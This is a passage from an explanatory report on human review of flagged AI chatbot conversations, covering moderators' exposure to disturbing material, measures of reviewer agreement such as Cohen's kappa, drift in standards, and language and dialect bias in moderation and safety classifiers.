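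Total exposure to disturbing conversations falls by a fifth. But if the company cuts its 200 reviewers by 80%, to match the share of reading the AI has taken over, each remaining reviewer sees four times as many disturbing conversations as before and spends about two hours a day on them, twice UNI's limit. To keep exposure per person at its old level, the company could cut only 40 reviewers.

Concentrating the exposure on fewer reviewers isn't necessarily worse overall, because 160 people no longer have any. Whether it is worse depends on whether seeing 20 disturbing conversations a day does more than four times as much harm as seeing five, which nobody has measured. UNI argues that AI leaves moderators with harder cases and a heavier burden. The example shows how that can happen, but UNI gives no figures for moderators' exposure before and after AI was introduced.

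A company can also have the AI take the cases that are both graphic and clear, such as plainly sexual stories about children, rather than the easiest ones. The AI would ban the account, and a person would read the text only if the user appealed or the case might go to the police. The AI could also estimate how graphic each remaining case is, so that the software can divide the worst ones evenly among reviewers. Either way, people should still read a random sample of the cases the AI closes, because otherwise nobody will notice the dangerous conversations it misses.

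Social media companies have gone furthest in replacing human reviewers with AI. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced hundreds of moderation job cuts in Britain in August 2025, and that dismissed moderators are now contesting them. TikTok and Meta have cut hundreds more jobs in Ireland and Spain. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the companies moved part of the work elsewhere, so AI did not replace all of it.

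*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the workload for certain formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline is therefore misleading if it suggests that nine in ten reviewers would be replaced.

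In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that "skeleton teams" were now moderating its platforms, some cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (both accounts are in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both could be right, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse in Amharic or on rare hard cases. Neither account covers whether the remaining moderators see more disturbing material than before, which an AI company would most need to know before copying Meta.

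### What courts and unions have demanded

The best-known legal outcome is the $52 million settlement Facebook reached in 2020 with American moderators who worked for its vendors. Each moderator was to receive at least $1,000, with another $1,500 for one diagnosed mental health condition and up to $6,000 for several (Tubefilter, 2020). By the time a court gave final approval in 2021, the settlement covered more than 14,000 people, according to Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*. That averages about $3,700 each before legal fees, which would not pay for much long-term treatment in the United States.

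The settlement also required Facebook to make its vendors provide coaching from licensed mental health counsellors, and to improve its review tools (PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators*). Chat reviewers would benefit more from the counselling than from the tools, which were meant to give moderators more control over how they saw images. The workplace terms covered all moderation for Facebook in the United States (Androvett's *Content Moderators Reach Class Settlement with Facebook for $52 Million*), but did not help moderators in Nairobi.

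In Europe, the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms publish what training and support they give their moderators. The Act doesn't set a minimum for either, so a platform that gives very little can comply by reporting it.

UNI's limits on exposure and its demands for counselling and aftercare are among eight protocols from 2025. The others cover productivity targets, training, secure jobs at a living wage, elected safety committees, migrant workers and the right to organise. The global alliance of moderators' unions addressed its demands to OpenAI as well as Meta and TikTok, according to Lomax (2025), in *African alliance tables protocols to safeguard moderators’ mental health*.

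The protocols are not law, so they become binding only if a company writes them into its contracts or a union wins them in bargaining. UNI was still promoting them in March 2026 (UN News (2026)). Teleperformance, a large vendor, agreed with UNI in 2022 not to oppose its workers' efforts to organise, and its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. An AI company that outsources its reviewing could require a similar promise in the vendor's contract and pay the vendor enough to keep that promise.

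## Measuring whether reviewers agree

Even rested, well-supported reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same conversation. If this happens often, what happens to a user depends partly on who reviews the case. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different reviewers give the same verdict on the same case. A company can measure it by having two people review some cases independently, but the percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading when few cases are dangerous.

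### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two reviewers who decided at random would also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each reviewer uses each verdict.

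Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged conversations.

| Invented example | Reviewer B escalates | Reviewer B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A escalates | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Reviewer A clears | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 960 of 1,000 cases, or 96%. Each escalates 3% of cases and clears 97%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or only 0.31.

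Their agreement on escalations is 33%, because each escalated 30 cases and the other escalated only 10 of those. (As a share of the 50 cases that either of them escalated, the figure would be 20%, so a company should say how it counts.)

Companies should publish the rate of agreement on escalations, here 33%, because the 96% overall agreement mostly reflects easy cases. Adding 9,000 obviously harmless conversations to the sample would raise overall agreement to 99.6%, even if the reviewers handled the difficult cases as before. Kappa would barely change, but few outsiders know how to interpret it, and the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92 if the reviewers escalated half the cases. The 33% is much easier to understand, since it means that when one reviewer escalates a conversation, there is a one in three chance that a colleague would have done the same. Companies should also publish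 the number of cases, because with only 50 in which anyone escalated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when more than two people rate each case or some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also count a disagreement between "low risk" and "moderate risk" as smaller than one between "no risk" and "imminent risk". In the example, alpha is also 0.31. Two related measures are Fleiss' kappa, for three or more raters, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), for numerical scores. For all these measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

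High agreement does not show that the verdicts are right. If one of the 950 people whom both reviewers cleared were planning an attack, none of these figures would change. Two reviewers will also agree if they follow the same bad rule or dismiss everything without reading it. Low agreement is more informative, because when one reviewer escalates a case and the other clears it, at least one of them has misapplied the criteria or the criteria are unclear.

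### What studies have found

No AI company appears to have published agreement figures for people who review live flagged conversations. The closest published figure is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental health situations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They did not judge whether the users were in danger.

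OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many clinicians rated each response or give a measure of agreement corrected for chance, such as kappa. Kappa would be between about 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians considered half of the responses undesirable, but between about 0.09 and 0.28 if they considered only a fifth undesirable.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, also asked clinicians to judge chatbots. Six clinicians from one company rated 90 simulated conversations. In most of these, an AI played a user at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians read each conversation, and alpha was 0.77. All three gave the same rating about three quarters of the time. When two disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Under the rubric, a single serious fault was enough for the worst rating, so a clinician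 who overlooked it could give the best one.

The same clinicians estimated the simulated users' suicide risk, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Their estimates matched the level the AI had been told to portray 72% of the time. Most of the other estimates were one level lower, though the AI may have portrayed the risk too mildly.

*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest comparison with chat review, because its raters had only text to go on. Five clinicians sorted 125 invented journal entries into no, low, moderate or high risk of suicidal thoughts. Exact agreement was 56%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. Kappa was 1.0 on the 21 entries where the clinicians were most confident and 0.12 on the 42 where they were least confident. A company could therefore ask reviewers to record their confidence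 and send the least certain cases to a second reviewer.

Holley and colleagues treated "no risk" and "low risk" as reasons not to intervene, and "moderate" and "high" as reasons to intervene. A disagreement between low and moderate risk therefore matters more than one between moderate and high, because it affects whether anyone intervenes. People also agree least in the middle of the scale, according to an earlier experiment described in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026). The trained psychotherapists in that experiment agreed poorly with one another and only moderately with their own earlier ratings.

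Threat assessment tools look better in research than in everyday use. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of such tools. The table covers the TRAP-18; the ERG22+, a British prison and probation tool; and *Der Screener – Islamismus*, a German checklist for jihadist extremism. All figures are corrected for chance.

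| Tool | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP-18 | A researcher and a graduate student | 58 | 0.76 |
| TRAP-18 | Two experts | 22 | 0.90 |
| ERG22+ | Two experienced researchers | 50 | 0.93 |
| ERG22+ | 33 trained practitioners | 2 | 0.47 and 0.59 |
| *Der Screener – Islamismus* | Eight practitioners | 6 | 0.80 |

The 33 practitioners probably represent a working team better than a pair of researchers does, although they rated only two cases. On one of those cases, agreement was 0.55 among the experienced practitioners and 0.29 among the others.

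None of the 20 studies tested whether a tool could predict violence. The raters assessed people whose outcomes were already known, so even near-perfect agreement about a past attacker doesn't show that anyone would have identified him beforehand. In one study that relied on public information, raters could not score about half of the TRAP-18 items in a typical case. Chat reviewers will have similar gaps in their information, so a company should also measure whether they agree on which items are unknown.

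Studies of a checklist for assessing young people's risk of violence have produced conflicting results on agreement between raters. In *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*, 33 ward staff each rated up to six of eight short case stories, and the ICC for the overall risk level was only 0.42. A later study with 139 professionals, *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, found excellent agreement on the risk level but poor agreement on several individual items. People can evidently reach the same verdict for different reasons, so reviewers should record their reasons along with their verdicts.

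Violence may also be harder to judge than suicide. In *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, which covered 30 cases in Dutch secure youth care, the ICC was 0.86 for final judgements of suicide risk but 0.62 for violence.

People who label text for AI safety research disagree about as often. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for labelling 225 prompts as harmful or safe, with at least two people labelling each prompt. The researchers had chosen borderline prompts that a strong classifier got wrong. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people rated each item in 13 language settings. Individuals matched the dataset's AI-generated labels 82% of the time overall and 73% of the time for chatbot responses, but these figures don't measure how often the raters agreed with each other.

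In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had four people label 392 test conversations using long written definitions. They compared the labels of three of the four, who were not unanimous on 30% of the conversations for non-violent crime, 4% for harassment and 2% for hate speech. The hate speech figure may be low because the test set has no hate speech category, so the labellers probably saw little of it to disagree about.

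AI raters also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in a safety dataset.

Studies label kappa values inconsistently, so it is better to compare the numbers and ignore the adjectives. Holley and colleagues call a kappa of 0.54 "moderate", while Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues call 0.59 "fair" and 0.80 "moderate". As a rough guide, a company whose reviewers reach 0.5 to 0.8 on realistic cases is doing about as well as trained people elsewhere. A company that reports more than 0.9 should check that its reviewers worked independently and that the sample included difficult cases.

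### Why standards drift

Reviewers who agree at first may apply different standards months later. One possible reason is that dangerous cases are rare, which can make people miss more of them. In a 2005 luggage-search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

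Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. For half the students, threatening faces became scarce after the first 200, and these students began to call more neutral faces threatening. In another experiment, 84 students judged research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare. When the researchers repeated the test with coloured dots, the shift persisted even among people they had warned about it or paid to stay consistent.

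Feedback explains part of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, people who were told after each answer whether they were right called fewer dots blue, while people who got no feedback called more dots blue.

Chat reviewers get little feedback, which might lead them to widen their idea of a threat. But participants in Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, got no feedback either, and they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Their results may differ from Lyu's because they had to find a letter T among many Ls, while Lyu's participants judged one dot at a time. Chat reviewers have to do both kinds of task, finding the important passage in a long transcript and then deciding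 what it means. The same person could overlook a real plan on page 40 of one conversation and mistake a joke in a short one for a threat, but nobody seems to have tested this.

In a study by Dewis and colleagues, 60 participants missed more targets when targets were rare. In most of their analyses, the researchers attributed most of this effect to mind wandering, which participants reported themselves. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was present, so a manager can't assume that a reviewer who spends longer on a case is reading it more carefully.

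Any feedback reviewers get may be one-sided. If investigators send back harmless cases but nobody discovers the dangerous ones that reviewers dismissed, reviewers will learn to escalate less.

Companies could counter this with gold cases, which have an agreed correct answer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for rare letters. They found more of them when the researchers mixed 50 extra targets, with feedback, into 250 ordinary trials. In a further experiment, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the extra ones, so gold cases should cover many kinds of threat. At the same rate, a reviewer with 50 real flags a day would need ten gold cases, which would add an hour of reading, much of it disturbing. One a day would be manageable but may be too few to help.

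Classifier scores can also influence reviewers. A reviewer who sees that a classifier rates a conversation 97% likely to be violent may look for violence and give too little thought to whether it is fiction. Reviewers who defer to such scores will also agree with each other more often, which makes the team look more reliable than it is.

In *AICompanionBench* (2026), an annotator labelled 2,123 conversations with AI companions, and these labels agreed with AI models' labels at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while consulting the models' predictions. The final labels may be more accurate, but they are no longer an independent check on the models.

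A company can measure how much reviewers defer to the classifier by hiding its score in a random half of the cases that two people read, then comparing how often they escalate in each half. This will underestimate the effect, because reviewers still know that the software flagged every case. Having reviewers write down the evidence on both sides before they see the score may reduce this deference. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports a related experiment in which moderators judged headlines they had seen before as more accurate, whether true or false. Prompts to think about accuracy protected them from this bias.

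Reviewers under time pressure are tempted to accept whatever the software suggests. Spence and DeMarco report that some social media moderators make thousands of decisions in a shift. Chat reviewers handle far fewer cases, but a quota can still push them to skim. Slowing them down may not be enough. Becker and colleagues note that people who were forced to wait before answering still missed rare targets.

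A public failure can quickly change the standards for escalating a conversation. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria after staff had reportedly argued over the Tumbler Ridge account, and reviewers elsewhere might start escalating more after such news even if their rubric stays the same. To detect this, a company can have reviewers rate the same set of old cases every few months, mixed in with new ones. Measuring agreement between reviewers will not detect the change if they all become stricter together. When the rubric itself changes, some reviewers should rate the set under the old version and others under the new one, so that the company can separate the rubric's effect from that of the news.

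### A procedure for improving agreement

Suppose a company wants two people to read 5% of the flags in the invented daily queue. The second reading would cover about 500 conversations and take 50 hours, which would occupy ten reviewers. But a random 5% would include only about 30 of the 581 cases that the first reviewers escalated. The company would do better to include more of the escalated cases and a random sample of the dismissed ones, then weight the results to match the whole queue. Berlin and Swanda used a similar method when they tested AI models on real chatbot conversations.

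The company can then work through six steps:

1. **Pilot the rubric.** A few reviewers apply a draft to about 50 old cases and discuss the results with the person who wrote it. This catches the worst gaps before they affect any users.
2. **Rate blind and twice.** Two reviewers read each case without seeing the other's verdict, the classifier's score or what happened later. Each records a verdict, a level of confidence and the passages that mattered most. A few cases should go back to the same reviewer a month later, to test whether people agree with themselves.
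3. **Separate ambiguous cases from careless errors.** Each reviewer looks at the passages the other relied on. Someone who says "I missed that line" has made a careless error, which may call for more time or shorter shifts. If both noticed the line and still disagree, the case or the rule is ambiguous.
4. **Adjudicate.** A third person decides the remaining disputes and gives reasons, without deleting the original verdicts. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the psychologist was the odd one out in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so a majority vote and a specialist's decision would usually give the same result.
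5. **Revise the rubric.** The policy writer adds a rule or worked example for disputes that are likely to recur. One strange case doesn't need its own rule.
6. **Retest on new cases.** Reviewers will remember the answers to the old ones.

Bentley and colleagues also checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha fell only slightly, from 0.81 in the first set to 0.77 across all three sets, but the study had no comparison group that went without the checks.

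### Is disagreement an error?

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, treat disagreement as evidence that a written definition is incomplete. They keep adding explicit rules until raters agree, and their definition of harassment is now more than 300 lines long. They argue that people can't keep this much in mind but AI models can. For non-violent crime, three models using the same definitions were not unanimous on 8% of conversations, compared with 30% for three people.

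Other researchers and companies treat some disagreement as useful information. OpenAI measures it partly to learn where clinicians' professional opinions differ. Disagreement among reviewers about a threat also makes it harder to call the risk negligible.

Whether more rules would reduce disagreement depends on what the reviewers disagree about. If they differ over whether the rubric covers threats against groups, the company should decide and write the answer down. If they understand the rule but cannot tell whether a user means what he wrote, more rules will not help, because what they lack is information about the user.

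Rules can improve agreement while making decisions worse. People agree fairly easily on concrete details. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* reported an ICC of 0.87 across 30 cases for whether an extremist had identified a target. A rule that requires a stated target, weapon and date would therefore probably produce excellent agreement, but it would miss attackers who left out any of these details. Berlin and Swanda count it as an error when their labellers flagged death threats with no identifiable target. That may be reasonable for a harassment filter, but a team trying to prevent attacks would want to read those threats.

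When reviewers disagree, the company still has to make one decision. In the 1,000-case example, it would investigate 10 cases if it required both reviewers to escalate, or 50 if one were enough. The additional 40 would take about 30 hours to investigate at 45 minutes each. Since a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary investigation, one vote should usually be enough at this stage, with a stricter test before anyone calls the police. Statistical methods can also give more weight to reliable reviewers, but the company should keep every original verdict, because disagreement that looks random in one case may turn out, over hundreds of cases, to follow the reviewers' languages or backgrounds.

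## Checking for bias of language, dialect and culture

Reviewers can agree with each other and still misread the same users every time. If nobody on the team knows that "stick" is American slang for a gun, a second reviewer will miss that meaning just as the first did. To find such mistakes, a company has to compare error rates across languages, dialects and groups of users.

A bias check has to compare both false alarms and missed harm across groups, since one group can be wrongly flagged more often and also protected less. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that both errors occur because moderation judges the words in a message instead of what the writer is doing with them.

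### How reviewers misread threats

Most of these mistakes come from taking words literally or from not knowing a second meaning.

| What the user writes | How an outsider may read it | What it may well mean |
|---|---|---|
| "May you bury me" (Levantine Arabic) | A wish to die | Affection, often from a parent to a child |
| "I want to die" (*me quiero morir*, Spanish) | Suicidal thoughts | Embarrassment |
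| "Allahu akbar" | A terrorist's cry | Prayer, relief or joy |
| A verse about stabbing a rival | A plan | Lyrics in the style of drill, a kind of rap full of violent boasts |
| "My grandmother talks to me at night" | Psychosis | Grief, which takes this form in many cultures |
| "I've got my stick on me" (American slang) | Carrying a piece of wood | Carrying a gun |
| "I'll cancel his CPF on Friday" (Brazilian Portuguese) | Paperwork, since the CPF is a tax number | A threat to kill him |

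The table gives only likely meanings. A Spanish speaker who writes *me quiero morir* after tripping in public is probably embarrassed, but one who writes it every night for a month may be suicidal.

A mistranslation can turn a harmless phrase into a threat. In October 2017 a Palestinian building worker posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and held him for several hours. The newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

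Translation software has improved a lot since then, but accurate translation does not solve the problem in the last row of the table. A reviewer given an accurate word-for-word translation of the Brazilian sentence might still dismiss a death threat as a question about tax.

Missed dangers can be fatal. In 2021, during the war in northern Ethiopia, Facebook users posted accusations against Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, with his name and photograph. His son says he reported the posts to Facebook before gunmen killed his father outside the family home that November. In a lawsuit in Kenya, the son argues that Meta had far too few moderators who could read Ethiopia's languages. The posts were public and, by his account, had been reported, so Facebook had a better chance of noticing them than an AI company has with a private chat in the same language.

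Reviewers can also misjudge a threat because of who seems to have written it. Most people with a serious mental illness never attack anyone, so a user's mention of schizophrenia is little evidence of danger without other signs in the conversation. Some reviewers may take the same angry message more seriously under a Muslim name than under a Christian one. Reviewers rarely notice this bias in themselves, so testing them for it is much more useful than asking them about it.

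### Evidence on dialect

African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, has its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that online workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the harmless tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users.

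The classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%, against 87.5%), probably because the workers had labelled most tweets in that dialect as offensive. A company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier treated speakers of the dialect better.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern with classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. One classifier marked as offensive 17.3% of tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and 6.5% of those by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. Nobody had checked these tweets by hand, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in content. When the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same slur or insult, the gap usually shrank but did not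 disappear.

These results concern offensive language, and people probably mistake dialect for offensive language more easily than for threats. One of the five datasets had a category for serious harassment, including threats, and the gap was smaller in that category (3.2% against 2.3%). But the classifier trained on that dataset found only 19% of the harassment in its own test data, so this is weak evidence that dialect matters less for threats.

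The classifiers from 2019 were simple by today's standards, but newer systems still have related problems. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text is safe) from 2025. It flagged 52% of harmless English sentences in which people used a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way.

Sap, Card and colleagues also tested a remedy. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of online workers. One group saw only the text, another also learned the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the likely race of the tweet's author. The table shows the workers' answers for tweets in African American English.

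| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing the dialect made workers about nine percentage points less likely to think a tweet could offend someone. Its effect on whether they were offended themselves was too small to distinguish from chance.

The test did not measure whether the workers became more accurate. The sample included tweets that earlier raters had labelled as abusive, so some of the drop could come from workers excusing real abuse. The researchers acknowledge that workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. In threat review, a reviewer with the same motive might dismiss a threat from someone who really means to kill.

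### Raters' attitudes and backgrounds

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English.

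In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in African American English somewhat more offensive than liberal raters did. Hiring reviewers of different races therefore doesn't guarantee that a team will read a dialect fairly. An employer can't reasonably screen staff for their politics or their score on a racism questionnaire, but it can check whether each reviewer treats matched cases alike.

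DICES, a public set of safety ratings, is closer to an AI company's work because its raters read chatbot conversations. For one part of the dataset, described in Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), *DICES Dataset*, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation had at most five turns. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people for careless work.

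A safety expert's verdicts, which five colleagues checked, differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. The expert may have been too strict, or the crowd may have missed problems that a specialist would spot. Either way, a company that replaced its specialists with a majority vote of a diverse panel would probably escalate fewer conversations.

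The DICES raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe, not whether the user was dangerous, so the figures don't show how far people of different backgrounds disagree about threats. A very large panel also takes a lot of reviewer time. The median rating took two minutes, so 104 readings of one short conversation take about three and a half hours.

Researchers have since looked for cheaper substitutes for human raters. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models can simulate the answers of human groups, and includes a larger part of DICES, with raters from the United States and India. A company that consulted simulated raters about an unfamiliar culture would still need real people from that culture to check the answers, and the model is likely to have the least information about the cultures for which the company most needs help.

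### Evidence on languages

The evidence closest to threat review comes from Meta. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), by the consultancy BSR, examines how Facebook and Instagram moderated Arabic and Hebrew content during the fighting that month. BSR carried out the review on the recommendation of Meta's Oversight Board, and it covers the rules on violence and incitement as well as those on dangerous organisations.

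Meta tended to wrongly remove more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and to leave up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. It may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. On peak days, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold.

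An employee in Meta's outsourced services wrongly added #AlAqsa to a blocklist after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. This hid the hashtag from search results. People had been using it to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier.

BSR found no intentional bias at Meta but several cases of unintentional bias, in which neutral rules or uneven resources affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers more. Rights groups disagreed, and in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) they accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. Auditing error rates cannot show whether bias was intentional, but a company has to correct the errors either way.

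The size of the gap is also unknown. BSR published no error rates, because Meta's data were not good enough for formal disclosure and nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules.

Meta did not launch a system to send Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect until November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. Meta expects the system to reduce errors, but its final update on BSR's recommendations gives no figures from before or after the change, so the effect is difficult to judge (Meta, 2025). Meta also decided not to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, citing limited resources.

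Moderators in other regions describe similar problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, studied the moderation of content in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases, drawing on interviews with moderators and company staff and a survey of 562 social media users.

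Tunisian moderators sometimes had to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans moderated most of the Tanzanian Kiswahili content. Some moderators read Tamil posts in machine translation without knowing the original language. Harmful posts in Quechua stayed up because the rules, written in Spanish, had no equivalents for the Quechua words. Some users posted in Quechua because they had noticed that nobody seemed to moderate it.

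In the survey, 58% of the Tamil respondents and 22% of the Kiswahili respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. Nobody checked whether the posts broke the rules, so these figures are not error rates. The interviews are better evidence of how the mistakes happen than of how common they are. In CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), one moderator said most of the errors came from moderators' poor understanding of the language. Users in the region had also noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar".

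The CDT studies are mostly about hate speech, nudity and political posts, and the moderators often had seconds to decide. A chat reviewer has more time and usually more text. But a private conversation has no other readers who might explain a joke or report a threat, so the reviewer depends even more on knowing the language.

The software that flags conversations may miss one, so that no reviewer sees it. Sabadin and colleagues tested five publicly available systems on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. Native speakers wrote or checked most of the sentences. The table shows how two of the larger systems did on implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swear words, and on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech.

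| System and error | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless sentences flagged | 26% | 31% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: implicit hate missed | 9% | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard: harmless sentences flagged | 61% | 64% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard: implicit hate missed | 1% | 4% | 16% | 40% |

Both systems miss more of the hate in Hindi than in any of the other ten languages. The Hindi in the test was written in Latin letters, as many people type it. Checking only false alarms would hide this problem, because by that measure both systems seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

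Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that makes safety software, though they did not test its products. The systems in the table were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech is outside their main task. The results cannot predict how often an AI company's own classifier misses threats, but they make it risky to infer from a short queue of flagged Hindi conversations that Hindi speakers write few threats. More Hindi-speaking reviewers would not help with conversations that the software never flags.

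*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the four languages CDT studied. It traces the failures to systemic problems as well as a shortage of data. Buying more Tamil text, for example, will probably not stop a company from repeating its mistakes if nobody there can read Tamil.

### An audit with matched conversations

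To test for bias, a company can give reviewers conversations that differ in only one respect. Suppose a user writes that he "could murder" his landlord, then asks how to get his deposit back. One version uses standard English and another uses African American English. A third keeps the standard English but changes the user's name from Daniel to Mohammed. If reviewers escalate one version more often than another, the difference comes from the dialect or the name.

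Native speakers should write the versions in other dialects and languages, because a translated sentence may sound odd or seem more or less severe than the original. Other native speakers should confirm that the versions are equally threatening. The set should also include dangerous conversations, because otherwise a team that dismissed every conversation would pass.

The company should mix the test conversations into the normal queue and never give the same reviewer two versions of one conversation. It should also spread the test conversations across the whole team, since a test with only two reviewers would mostly measure those two people's biases.

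The number of conversations matters more than many companies realise. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of harmless conversations that reviewers wrongly mark as dangerous in two groups. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of harmless conversations in one group and 6% in the other, the formula gives about 370 harmless conversations per group. The company would expect about 7 false alarms in the first group and 22 in the second. With only 100 conversations per group, it would expect 2 and 6, and would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

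At six minutes each, 740 conversations take 74 hours to read, or about 15 reviewer shifts. The formula assumes that the cases are separate, but a test that uses matched versions of the same conversation can require fewer, at best about 200 pairs, because a conversation that is hard to judge is hard in both versions.

A gap between 2% and 6% matters more if the classifier is biased too, because errors multiply between stages. Suppose the classifier flags harmless conversations twice as often in the second group, 0.2% of them instead of 0.1%. Then 120 in every million harmless conversations from that group would reach an investigator, compared with 20 in a million from the first. Checking only the reviewers would reveal a threefold difference instead of the full sixfold one.

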